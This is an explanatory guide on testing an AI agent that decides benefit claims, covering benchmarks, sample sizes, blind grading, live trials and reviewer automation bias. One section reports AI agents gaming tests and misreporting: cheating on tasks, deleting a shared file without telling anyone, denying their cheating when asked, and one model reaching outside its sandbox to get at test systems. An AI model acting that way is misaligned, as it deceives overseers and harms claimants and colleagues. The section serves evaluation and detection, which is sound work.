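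One could object that the standard is unreasonably high. Rystrøm and colleagues say they didn't consider how much effort such a benchmark would take or whether anyone could build it. An agency also doesn't need to get everything from one test, since it could take accuracy from one source and work out costs from the supplier's price list. It seems sensible to use the criteria as Rystrøm and colleagues do, to judge how strong the evidence is, so that a benchmark that meets four of them is more informative than one that meets two.

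The six don't include repeat reliability, so it would be odd to stop there. The researchers considered including robustness, which covers it, but found that papers defined robustness in too many ways.

The gap doesn't seem to have closed since January. In late November, Artificial Analysis listed about 40 evaluations on its site, including tests of legal work, medical records, banking support and business software. GDPval, with its 25 government tasks, was the closest to public administration.

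### What a general score is worth

Suppliers can fairly reply that general benchmarks measure abilities an agent needs to decide claims, such as reading long documents, following written rules, using several pieces of software and keeping track of what it has already done. A model that fails at these is unlikely to do well with benefit law. Rystrøm and colleagues concede the point for tests such as WorkArena, which covers common office software tasks that are not specific to government. Benchmarks also show how quickly agents are improving, so an agency that rejected them in 2024 because they failed half the tasks in tau-bench should reconsider them.

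One objection to these tests is that they leave out the agency's own rules and records, which cause much of the difficulty. Tau-bench's rules are short, consistent and complete because they were written for the test. A benefits office may have a statute, forty years of amendments, and circulars that contradict one another. Its database may contain three people with the same name and birthday, or an address that nobody has updated since 2019. An agent could follow rules very well and still decide a claim incorrectly because it followed the wrong circular.

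Published test scores are more useful for ruling out a system than for approving one. A poor score on a test that resembles the job is a good reason to hold off paying for a trial and wait for the next version. A good score is a reason to go ahead with the trial, but it can't replace one. No published score gives the error rate on this office's routine claims or the hours that examiners would still have to work, and the supplier's promise depends on both. To measure them, the office has to build a test from its own cases.

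### Questions about a supplier's score

Suppose the supplier of the claims agent advertises "94% on a leading agent benchmark". The office could ask these questions before it spends anything:

- What did the system have to do? The supplier should be able to show ten of the tasks. An examiner can tell within an hour whether they look like claims.
- Is the tested system the one for sale? OpenAI notes that its published figures are the best from any effort setting, and that results in its research environment may differ from those in ChatGPT. Effort settings control how long a model reasons before it answers, and they can matter enormously. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 67.6% to 35.3% on the family measure when they turned the effort down. A cheap contract may well include the lower setting.
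- What counts as a success? Ninety-four per cent could mean finished tasks, partial credit for steps, or work that a grader liked at least as much as a person's.
- How many tries did the system get? On *Humanity's First Exam*, even the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, almost always got at least one answer right in the 16 attempts at a family (98.8%). It got all 16 right only 18.6% of the time. Both numbers are honest, and a brochure will contain the first.
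- Who graded the work? The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on older models. On newer ones it was far too lenient, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. It still put the models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge may be good enough for comparing two products but not for predicting an error rate.
- Could the model have seen the answers in training? GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known software flaws. OpenAI worried about this problem and made a new version from flaws of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%. The new flaws may simply be harder, but a supplier who has only results on old public tasks should expect the question.
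- What did each success cost? The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. With 15.8% of projects accepted, that could come to about $950 per accepted project if the model always spent the full amount, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Actual spending was lower. An office should also add the time its staff need to find out which results are acceptable.
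- How did people do on the same tasks? Without a human score, 94% might be better than the office's examiners or much worse.
- Whom did the errors affect? Few suppliers will have an answer, since so few benchmarks report fairness. The office should then plan to measure it, and choose the groups before it sees any results.

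## Testing the system on the agency's own cases

The hypothetical benefits office closes about 200,000 claims a year, more than enough for its own test. Its supplier has promised that the agent will decide 70% of the routine claims with an error rate at most one percentage point above the examiners'. To check this, the office gives the agent a sample of closed claims without their outcomes and has examiners decide the same claims again. Graders then score both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the agent. The test doesn't affect anyone's benefits, so even a very bad system does no harm at this stage.

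A careless choice of claims or graders can easily shift the result by more than the one point in the promise.

### Choosing and preparing the claims

Most of the sample should be drawn at random from the routine claims the office closed in the past year, because managers who pick "typical" claims by hand tend to pick tidy ones. Claims that arrived after the supplier finished the version on offer are the safest, because nobody can have used them to train or adjust it.

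A random sample contains few unusual claims, though. If 2% of routine claimants have two employers, a sample of 1,190 includes about 24 of them, which is too few to learn much from. The office can add another 300 such claims. It can do the same for claims where a mistake would be most harmful, such as those from people with no other income. To get the overall error rate, it then has to weight each type of claim by its real share:

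overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Here w is a type's share of the real workload and e is the error rate for that type. Suppose the agent gets 20% of the two-employer claims wrong and 3% of the others. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.3%. If the office pooled all 1,490 claims, it would get an error rate of 6.7% and might reject a decent system. The 20% rate is still useful, because the office could leave two-employer claims with its examiners.

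To test an agent on a past claim, the office needs a copy of the file and the databases as they stood on the day the claim arrived. Deleting the decision letter isn't enough to hide the outcome, because the examiner may have written "partner still at address" in the notes, and an agent with access to the live payments database could look up what the claimant has received since.

But the original examiner may have asked for a third payslip and rung the landlord, and on the first day the file contains neither the payslip nor the landlord's answer. The office can withhold this information unless the agent, or the examiner in the test, asks for it. An agent that never asks has to decide without it, as it would in real life. If the agent asks a sensible question that nobody asked at the time, the file will have no answer, and the testers should count that claim separately.

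The sample should include a few claims that are impossible to decide, for instance because proof of identity never arrived. The agent should *escalate* these, which means passing them to a member of staff. An agent that makes up a plausible answer instead has failed, even if the claimant later turned out to be eligible.

### Settling the right answer

For its human baseline, the office can use two experts, with a third to settle disagreements. The experts should finish before anyone looks at the agent's decisions, which may otherwise influence theirs.

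A third opinion works well if one expert overlooked a payslip, but if the rules allow two answers, it only hides the ambiguity. In that case, the office could accept either answer or ask its policy team for a ruling. It shouldn't drop the disputed claims, which are probably among the hardest in the sample.

Britain's Department for Transport ran into this difficulty when it tested an AI tool that sorts replies to public consultations by theme. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) concluded that a perfect score was often unachievable because the human answers contained mistakes and legitimate differences of opinion.

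Raw agreement with staff can also make a system look better than it is. If the office grants 90% of claims, a program that grants every claim agrees with the examiners 90% of the time and never spots an ineligible one. Cohen's kappa, which the transport analysts report next to raw agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that grants everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so kappa is 0. The transport tool agreed with people on 93% of individual classifications, but its kappa was only 0.71, because most themes are absent from most replies and it is easy to agree that they are absent.

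### Weighing wrong refusals against wrong payments

Suppose that examiners wrongly refuse 1.5% of routine claims and overpay 2.5%, for a total error rate of 4%. An agent that wrongly refuses 2.5% and overpays 1.5% has the same total error rate, but over the 112,000 claims it is supposed to decide each year, it would wrongly refuse about 1,120 more people than the examiners would.

The office could weight each type of error. If it decides that a wrong refusal is three times as bad as an overpayment, the examiners score 3 × 1.5 + 2.5 = 7.0 and the agent scores 3 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 9.0, so the agent is clearly worse. But the number three is hard to defend. An overpayment can also harm the claimant, since the office may demand the money back a year after the claimant has spent it.

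Separate limits are easier to explain. The office might allow no more than half a point of extra wrong refusals and one point of extra overpayments, and reject an agent that breaks either limit. It should also separate trivial errors from serious ones, since paying someone £2 a month too little is less serious than paying them nothing. These decisions determine whom the state protects from its own mistakes, so senior officials or ministers should make them. They should do so before anyone has seen the results, because afterwards it would be tempting to choose weights that let the preferred system pass.

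### How many claims the test needs

The agent passes if the office can be reasonably sure that its error rate is not above the examiners' by more than the non-inferiority margin. A standard formula gives the number of claims for each side, the agent and the examiners:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the error rate the office expects from both the agent and the examiners, and d is the margin. With z₁ = 1.645, an agent that is worse than the examiners by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing. With z₂ = 0.842, an agent that is exactly as good as the examiners has an 80% chance of passing. For p = 4% and a margin of two points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0768 / 0.0004, or about 1,190 claims. Halving the margin quadruples the number of claims, so the one-point margin in the supplier's promise requires about 4,750.

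Suppose the examiners make 48 errors in a test with 1,190 claims on each side. An agent would pass the two-point test with 55 errors and fail with 56. Its measured error rate can therefore be only about 0.6 points higher than the examiners', because the rest of the margin allows for chance differences between the samples. An agent as accurate as the examiners would still fail one time in five. An office that finds this too harsh can raise that agent's chance of passing to 90% by using about 1,650 claims on each side.

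The formula assumes that the agent and the examiners decide different claims. If they decide the same ones, 1,190 claims are normally enough for both. The office may need fewer if they tend to get the same difficult claims wrong. If half of the examiners' errors were also the agent's, about 620 would be enough.

Rare but serious harm needs a different calculation. If the office checks n claims and finds none in which the agent stopped the only income of somebody entitled to it, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate of this error is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate r, since a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the office needs about 3,000 claims without a single case. If it finds one case, it needs about 4,750 claims in total, with no second case.

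If the true rate were at that bound of 1 in 1,000, the system would still harm 112 people a year across the 112,000 claims. The extra high-harm claims in the sample let the agency reach the same bound by testing far fewer claims. If this harm can only happen in a tenth of claims, finding no cases of it in 300 claims from that tenth puts the upper bound at 1 in 100 for that group, which is 1 in 1,000 overall.

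| What the office wants to show | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate at most 2 points above the examiners' 4% | 1,190 |
| Error rate at most 1 point above the examiners' 4% | 4,750 |
| Wrong refusals at most half a point above the examiners' 1.5% | 7,300 |
| Error rate in one group of claimants at most 3 points above the examiners' 4% | 530 |
| A rare harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims, if the test finds none | 3,000 |

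A test of this size is feasible. A routine claim takes half an hour, so if one examiner and two experts each decide 4,750 claims, the test takes about 7,100 hours, plus the time of the third expert and the graders. The supplier promises to save 40,000 hours a year. The one-point test would be impractical for a small office with 5,000 claims a year, because it would use nearly all of them. Such an office might have to join with similar offices or accept a wider margin.

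The office also has to decide how to treat claims that the agent escalates. If the agent decides 70% of routine claims and escalates the rest, the sample needs about 6,800 claims to yield 4,750 decisions. The examiners' error rate must then be measured on those same 4,750 claims. Suppose that examiners get 2% of the easier 70% wrong and almost 9% of the rest, for an average of 4%. An agent that decides only the easier claims and gets 4.5% of them wrong would look acceptable compared with the 4% average, but it would make more than twice as many errors as the examiners on those claims.

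Any claim a supplier may make that the agent escalates whenever it is unsure also needs testing. The transport analysts had hoped to use the AI models' probabilities as a warning sign, but the models assigned probabilities close to 100% to every classification, including those that human reviewers rejected.

### How blind graders change the result

The best-known blind comparison of an AI system with public servants comes from Australia, but it is too old to show how well current AI performs. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, hired Amazon's cloud business AWS to run the test between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to interest.co.nz. The AI model Llama2-70B and ten ASIC staff of varying seniority were given similar instructions for summarising public submissions to an inquiry. Reviewers who didn't know that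 AI was involved scored all the summaries. Staff scored 81% and the model 47%, according to an article from the news site Crikey quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

The scores for each criterion are more informative than the totals. According to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, the model got 10 points out of 15 for coherence, close to the 12 for staff, but only 5 for finding recommendations on conflicts of interest. Its summaries could easily have impressed someone who skimmed them without the originals, but they missed much of what the regulator wanted to know. The reviewers also thought that the AI summaries could create extra work, because staff would have to check the facts (regulator's report, quoted in Riotact, 2024).

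The result doesn't show how well the systems on sale in late 2026 would perform. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that AWS pointed to promising new models released during the trial. The trial's design remains more useful than its result, although the blinding partly failed. Three of the five reviewers said they had guessed they were looking at AI text, according to an excerpt from Crikey's article in *Crikey, humans better at something!* (2024).

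A benefits office can make it harder for graders to tell whether the AI agent or an examiner decided a claim by putting every decision into the same form, with fields for the outcome, the amount, the start date and the reasons. The agent's reasons may still read differently from an examiner's, so the graders should guess at the end who decided each claim to show the office how often they could tell. A simple program can compare outcomes and amounts with the experts' answers, so the graders need to judge only whether the reasons are correct and complete.

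The newer British comparisons are much larger, but reviewers in most of them saw the AI system's answer before giving their own. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that finds themes in consultation replies and marks which replies mention them. In its *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 replies to a consultation on health and disability benefits. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of the replies in the main phase. In an earlier phase, two reviewers checked each reply and gave identical final answers for 65% of them.

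The evaluation also uses a measure called F1, which combines the share of correct themes that the tool found (recall) with the share of its themes that were correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer ticks two themes and Consult finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's F1 averaged 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concluded that Consult performed at least as well as a human process.

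That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer and changed only what they disagreed with. If two reviewers each keep Consult's answer for 73% of replies, and decide independently, both will keep it for about 53% (0.73 × 0.73). On the rest, they match only if they happen to make the same change. Consult will tend to look closer to each reviewer than the reviewers are to each other, even if its answers are mediocre. The two figures also come from different phases, and between them policy experts gave more feedback on the list of themes.

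The reviewers added 19,047 themes, removed 6,498, and spent longer on longer replies, so they were not just approving the answers they were shown. But the median check took 19 seconds, and a reviewer who is shown an answer may well miss things they would notice if they started with a blank form.

On replies from an organised campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers themselves. In the second phase, with one reviewer per reply, it scored 0.86. The difference probably has more to do with the reviewers, the replies or the list of themes than with any improvement in the tool.

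The transport ministry tested its tool against replies that people had sorted without seeing the tool's answer, and the average F1 was 0.75. The average was 0.93 when people had corrected the tool's answers instead.

| Test | Reviewers saw the AI answer first | Result for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Australian summaries (2024) | No | 47%, against 81% for staff |
| Consult, Scottish consultation | Yes | F1 of 0.76 |
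| Consult, benefits consultation | Yes | F1 of 0.816 |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | F1 of 0.75 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | F1 of 0.93 |

The Scottish figure comes from *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025), the first test of Consult on a live consultation. Seeing the answer first only partly explains the gap between the two transport figures, because the consultations were different and the ministry upgraded its models along the way. For eight of the 11 questions in the blind test, the human answers also came partly from crowd workers. Still, an office that expected 0.93 could get a lower figure. When the transport analysts compared people with one another on some of the questions, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, or better. That is decent evidence that current AI can match staff at this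 kind of sorting.

Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies for a review of the English and Welsh water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the result, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The tool's results matched those of human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams' results matched each other 55% of the time.

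Success with consultations doesn't transfer easily to benefit claims. A minister who reads a consultation report wants to know which themes came up most, and mistakes on individual replies largely cancel out. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved a theme by only half a place in the ranking on average. Mistakes on benefit claims don't cancel out in this way, because overpaying one person doesn't help another whose claim the agent wrongly refused.

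### Groups of claimants, repeated runs and changed wording

An overall error rate of 4% can hide a much higher rate for people with poor English, irregular earnings or a disability. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would have only about 60 claims in a sample of 1,190. At a 4% error rate, the office would expect two or three errors among them, too few to measure the group's error rate reliably. The office should draw about 530 claims for each group that matters, which is enough to check that the agent is at most three percentage points worse than the examiners.

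The transport analysts compared their tool's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent pattern. But their data included only seven people without formal qualifications and 11 aged 70 or over, too few to analyse. They had also recruited everyone through an online research platform, which suggests that even the people with English as a second language wrote it fairly well. The people who were missing or scarce in this data are some of the most important for a benefits office to include in its own test. The Consult evaluation had far more data on disability. Reviewers changed the themes in 27.0% of replies from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of replies from people who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers who saw Consult's answer first might have missed the same problems in both groups.

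The comparison should always include the difference in the examiners' own error rates between groups. If examiners get 8% of claims in poor English and 4% of other claims wrong, an agent with error rates of 6% and 4% is still less accurate on claims in poor English, but makes fewer errors on them than the examiners do now. The experts' answers could also be biased, so it helps to hide names and other personal details from them when these are irrelevant to the decision.

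To measure repeat reliability, the office should run a few hundred claims several times each. The transport analysts averaged their theme-finding results over five runs. Five runs of 1,000 claims don't count as 5,000 claims, because the sample contains only 1,000 sets of facts. For the comparison with examiners, the office should use a single run, since the agent will normally decide each claim once. Some products run several models and take a majority vote, which improved the transport tool's results. If the office wants to buy such a product, it should test it with voting switched on and include the extra runs in the price.

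The wording of a claim can also affect the decision. One claimant writes "my husband moved out in March" and another "I have lived alone since March". To test this, the office can reword a few hundred claims without changing the facts, for example by adding spelling mistakes, describing events in a different order or using a translation from another language. An expert has to confirm that each new version means the same as the original. If the decision changes, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, and the office can discover this without knowing the right answer. The transport analysts found that minor changes to their agent's instructions also altered the results, so the office should test the exact instructions it plans to use.

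### Checking that the system did the work

An AI agent can get a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking* or cheating. An agent in the benefits test might find an old payment record and copy the amount. It might also close difficult claims as "withdrawn" after sending claimants letters that nobody could answer, which would improve its error rate but leave those claimants without money.

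Models differ enormously in how often they do such things. The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

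| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is at the bottom of this table, but it was the best of the three models in Canale's experiment with company reviews. A model can evidently be good at office decisions and still cheat a lot elsewhere. Gray Swan's rates don't predict what an agent would do with benefit claims, where there may be fewer or different shortcuts. But they are a good reason to ask the supplier which model the product uses, and to check more transcripts if that model is in the lower half of the table.

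Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention it either. AISI uses a second AI model to search the records for cheating, and its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing results about what a model can do.

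One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a setup error. The model tried so persistently to get around the error that it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's test systems. This is another reason for the benefits office to include some impossible claims, and to run the test on a copy of its databases with no route to the live ones.

The instructions can also affect whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The office should therefore tell the agent to decide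 claims correctly, without describing how the test scores them. If the product lets several agents share notes, the office should test them together, since one agent's bad shortcut could spread to the others.

The agency can also plant shortcuts in its test cases to see whether the system takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computing tasks, so that a program can automatically recognise when an agent takes one. A benefits office could put a folder called "final decisions" next to the case files, fill it with wrong answers and log who opens it. An agent that copied from the folder would appear in the log and repeat the wrong answers.

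Traps only catch the shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so staff still need to read full records of what the agent did. A reasonable start would be 200 randomly chosen records, plus every record for the high-harm claims. A correct decision counts only if the agent based it on the evidence in the claim.

### Who runs the test and when to repeat it

The people who built a system have usually also tested it. AWS ran the Australian trial and wrote the report, the Incubator for AI evaluated its own system, Consult, and the transport ministry and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the tool they had developed together. There is no sign that any of them cheated, and AWS published a result that was bad for AI. But builders make dozens of small decisions when they test a system, such as which replies to exclude, and it is hard to be impartial in all of them when a good result means more work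 or more funding.

A benefits office would do better to let its internal auditors or another agency run the final test, because the team that stands to gain from the savings shouldn't choose the claims or the graders. Agencies can also share a test platform. According to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*, 25 US federal agencies use USAi, the General Services Administration's platform for testing AI tools, and the GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. A shared platform saves each agency from building a secure test environment, but each agency still has to supply its own claims and correct answers.

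The supplier needs some real claims to set up the agent, so the office can split its sample into practice claims, which the supplier may study, and locked claims, which it never sees. The transport analysts acknowledge that they may have fitted their tool indirectly to the test data, because they kept improving it on the same datasets. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. The test on the locked claims should run on servers that the agency controls, or under a contract that forbids the supplier to keep or read the claims. This also protects the claimants, whose files contain addresses, illnesses and bank details. After the test, the supplier should get the overall scores and a description of the main types of error, but not the claims.

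The office should also limit the number of attempts. An agent that falls short by exactly the full margin has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier could try ten slightly different versions of such an agent, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. If an agent passes after several failures, requiring it to pass again on new claims would prevent most of these lucky results.

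A pass applies only to the version that the office tested. When the transport ministry changed models, its analysts had to rewrite the instructions and evaluate the tool again, which was much easier because they had an automatic test ready. At the benefits office, a new version can decide the stored claims overnight, and a program can list the decisions that differ from the old version's. If 40 of 1,190 decisions change, the experts' answers already show which changes are improvements, and graders only need to read the new reasons. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version running until the office has tested the new one.

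But stored claims go out of date. A new benefit rule changes the right answers, and the workload may change even if the rules don't. The Incubator for AI had to test Consult before the benefits consultation closed, so afterwards it checked another 200 replies to each question in case the later ones were different. The average F1 was 0.849, slightly better than before. A benefits office could replace a quarter of its locked claims every three months with newly closed ones and move the old ones to the practice set.

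## Running a live trial while staff are still in place

Testing the agent on closed claims can show whether it reaches the right decision, but not what happens afterwards. A claimant who gets a confusing letter may ring the office, appeal or give up. A database may fail on a busy Monday, and examiners may trust the agent too much or stop using it. The invented benefits office can find out only by using the agent on new claims, preferably while all 100 examiners are still there to take the work back.

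### Four stages

The office can begin with a *shadow run*, in which the agent processes live claims but staff still make every decision that takes effect and don't see the agent's answers. Next, examiners see the agent's proposed decisions and approve or change them. The agent then decides a small random share of claims by itself, and later a larger share. The lengths and limits in this table are only examples.

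| Stage | What closed claims cannot reveal | Length | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Outdated or missing data, breakdowns, new kinds of claim | 3 months | More errors than the margin allows, or any action that reaches a claimant |
| Staff approve each decision | Checking time, errors that examiners miss | 3 months | Agent and examiner together make more errors than examiners alone |
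| Agent decides a tenth of the claims it can handle | Appeals, repeat calls, people who give up | 6 months, plus time for appeals | A claimant wrongly loses their only income, or wrong refusals exceed the limit |
| Agent decides half of them | Rare errors, strain on other teams | 6 months | Queues grow elsewhere, or the agent breaks an earlier limit |

In the shadow run, the agent should decide about 9,300 claims a month. If it disagrees with the examiners on 7% of them, experts will have about 650 claims a month to settle. They should also check a random sample of the claims where the agent and examiners agree, because both can be wrong. The shadow run can't test the agent's questions to claimants, because claimants would then get letters from both the agent and the examiner.

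Once examiners work with the agent, the office can measure how long they take to check a proposal. It may also find that they lose interest. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week live pilot of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles, who tended to use it less over time.

For the small share, the agent works through every routine claim and marks those it is ready to decide. A lottery picks a tenth of the marked claims, and the agent's decision takes effect on those. Examiners decide the rest as usual. In six months the agent would decide about 5,600 claims, enough to check the one-point margin. If it got 8% wrong and the examiners 4%, the trial would cause about 220 extra wrong decisions. The same agent would cause almost 4,500 extra wrong decisions a year if it took over all 112,000 claims. Where the law requires an official to make refusals, the agent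 can decide only the claims it would grant.

Some errors may be too rare to appear in the small share. An error that affects 1 claim in 10,000 has only a 43% chance of occurring at least once among 5,600 claims, but a 94% chance among the 28,000 claims of the last stage. At least one of the stages in which the agent decides alone should include the busiest weeks of the year, such as when new benefit rates take effect.

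The office should set the limits for stopping the trial beforehand and give the power to stop it to someone who doesn't depend on the promised savings. One serious case is reason enough to pause and look for the cause. Ordinary error rates vary by chance, so the office should wait longer before acting on them. If it checks six months separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. It can avoid most false alarms by using a stricter threshold for the monthly checks than for the final one.

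All this takes about a year and a half, and the supplier will probably release several new versions in that time. The office can test each one on the stored claims and in a short shadow run, then move it into the trial at the current stage without starting again, keeping separate results for each version.

### Why random assignment matters

A trial in Colorado shows how misleading it can be to skip the lottery, switch the agent on for everyone and compare this year with last year. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight state adjudicators, who decide unemployment claims. An AI system drafted the follow-up questions that adjudicators send to claimants and employers. Each adjudicator worked with the system in some weeks and without it in others, on a sample of 200 past claims. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of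 drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

The reviewers preferred the system's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31%. They also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. A before-and-after study might have missed this second result and recommended buying the system. The reviewers had no clear preference between the drafts adjudicators wrote with AI and those they wrote without it. The system saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance.

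The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, or they may have had more time than colleagues with a backlog. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). If they hadn't also spent weeks working without the AI system, researchers would have credited the system for their performance. Asking the adjudicators wouldn't have helped much either, since all eight found the system useful and half thought it saved time. The system was a small model that is now old, so the trial is weak evidence of what current AI could do for the same adjudicators.

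The office has to let a computer assign claims at random, because examiners who could choose would probably send the agent the easy ones. A claim that the agent starts and then hands back should still count in the agent's group. Otherwise, giving up on difficult claimants could improve the agent's record. Members of one household should be in the same group, since a decision about one often affects the others.

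The two groups can also influence each other. If the agent frees some of the examiners' time, they may decide the comparison claims faster too, and the difference between the groups will understate the benefit. If claims the agent passes back are handled first, the comparison claims will slow down and the agent will look better than it is. An agency with many offices can largely avoid this by choosing at random which offices start first.

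### How reviewers come to accept errors

Staff approval, in which an examiner signs every decision, protects claimants only if examiners notice the agent's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food benefits and have to know much the same rules as public officials do. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the benefits programme. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

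On average the suggestions helped a lot. Caseworkers without them got 49% of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. But a wrong suggestion was worse than none, especially on easy questions, where it cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. (Only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion, so these figures are rough.) The caseworkers' opinion of their chatbot had almost no relation to its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of hard questions right with a chatbot that was never wrong.

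A reviewer can therefore make the agent's decisions better or worse. The error rate after review is

e = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)s

where a is the agent's error rate, c is the share of its errors that examiners catch, and s is the share of its correct proposals that they change to wrong ones. Suppose the agent gets 4% of claims wrong and examiners spoil 1% of its correct proposals. If they catch half of its errors, about 3% of the final decisions are wrong. If they catch only a fifth, the figure is 4.2%, slightly worse than the 4% that examiners get wrong without any agent.

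Reviewers may also be more forgiving of an AI system's errors when those errors are too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a piece of schoolwork with a clearly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own marks were further from the fair one if the 5 was labelled as an AI system's rather than a colleague's. The estimated difference was 22%, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no clear difference. If examiners behave like these teachers, they will be more likely to let through an agent's wrong refusals than a colleague's, and wrong refusals harm claimants more than wrong approvals do.

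Other studies are more encouraging. The Colorado adjudicators sent only 22% of the AI drafts unchanged, and the quality reviewers preferred the edited versions. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found no automation bias among 1,345 civil servants, though the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials may have been unusually wary of algorithms. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of cases, compared with 18% for members of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, found much weaker automation bias when experts did a task from their real job. Experienced examiners would therefore probably do better than the Los Angeles caseworkers, who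 cover a dozen or more programmes.

But these experiments were short, and an examiner may approve the agent's proposals for years. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over about seven months. The programmers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found rising approval among reviewers of AI code, but no decline in the language of their comments, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to carelessness.

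The benefits office can measure carelessness by planting errors. Each month it could add 100 proposals with known mistakes to the examiners' work and intercept them before they affect a payment. If examiners catch 60 in the first month and 30 in the third, they are paying less attention, regardless of any change in the agent's accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. An office could try both while it still has enough staff.

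Changing a proposal should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen with Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit eligibility. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification, which quality staff then check. Under time pressure, many people would click "approve" instead.

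When the agent starts to decide claims alone, examiners see only the claims it passes on. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. An agent that is confident but wrong about a claim will not pass it on, so examiners should also check a random sample of the claims the agent has decided.

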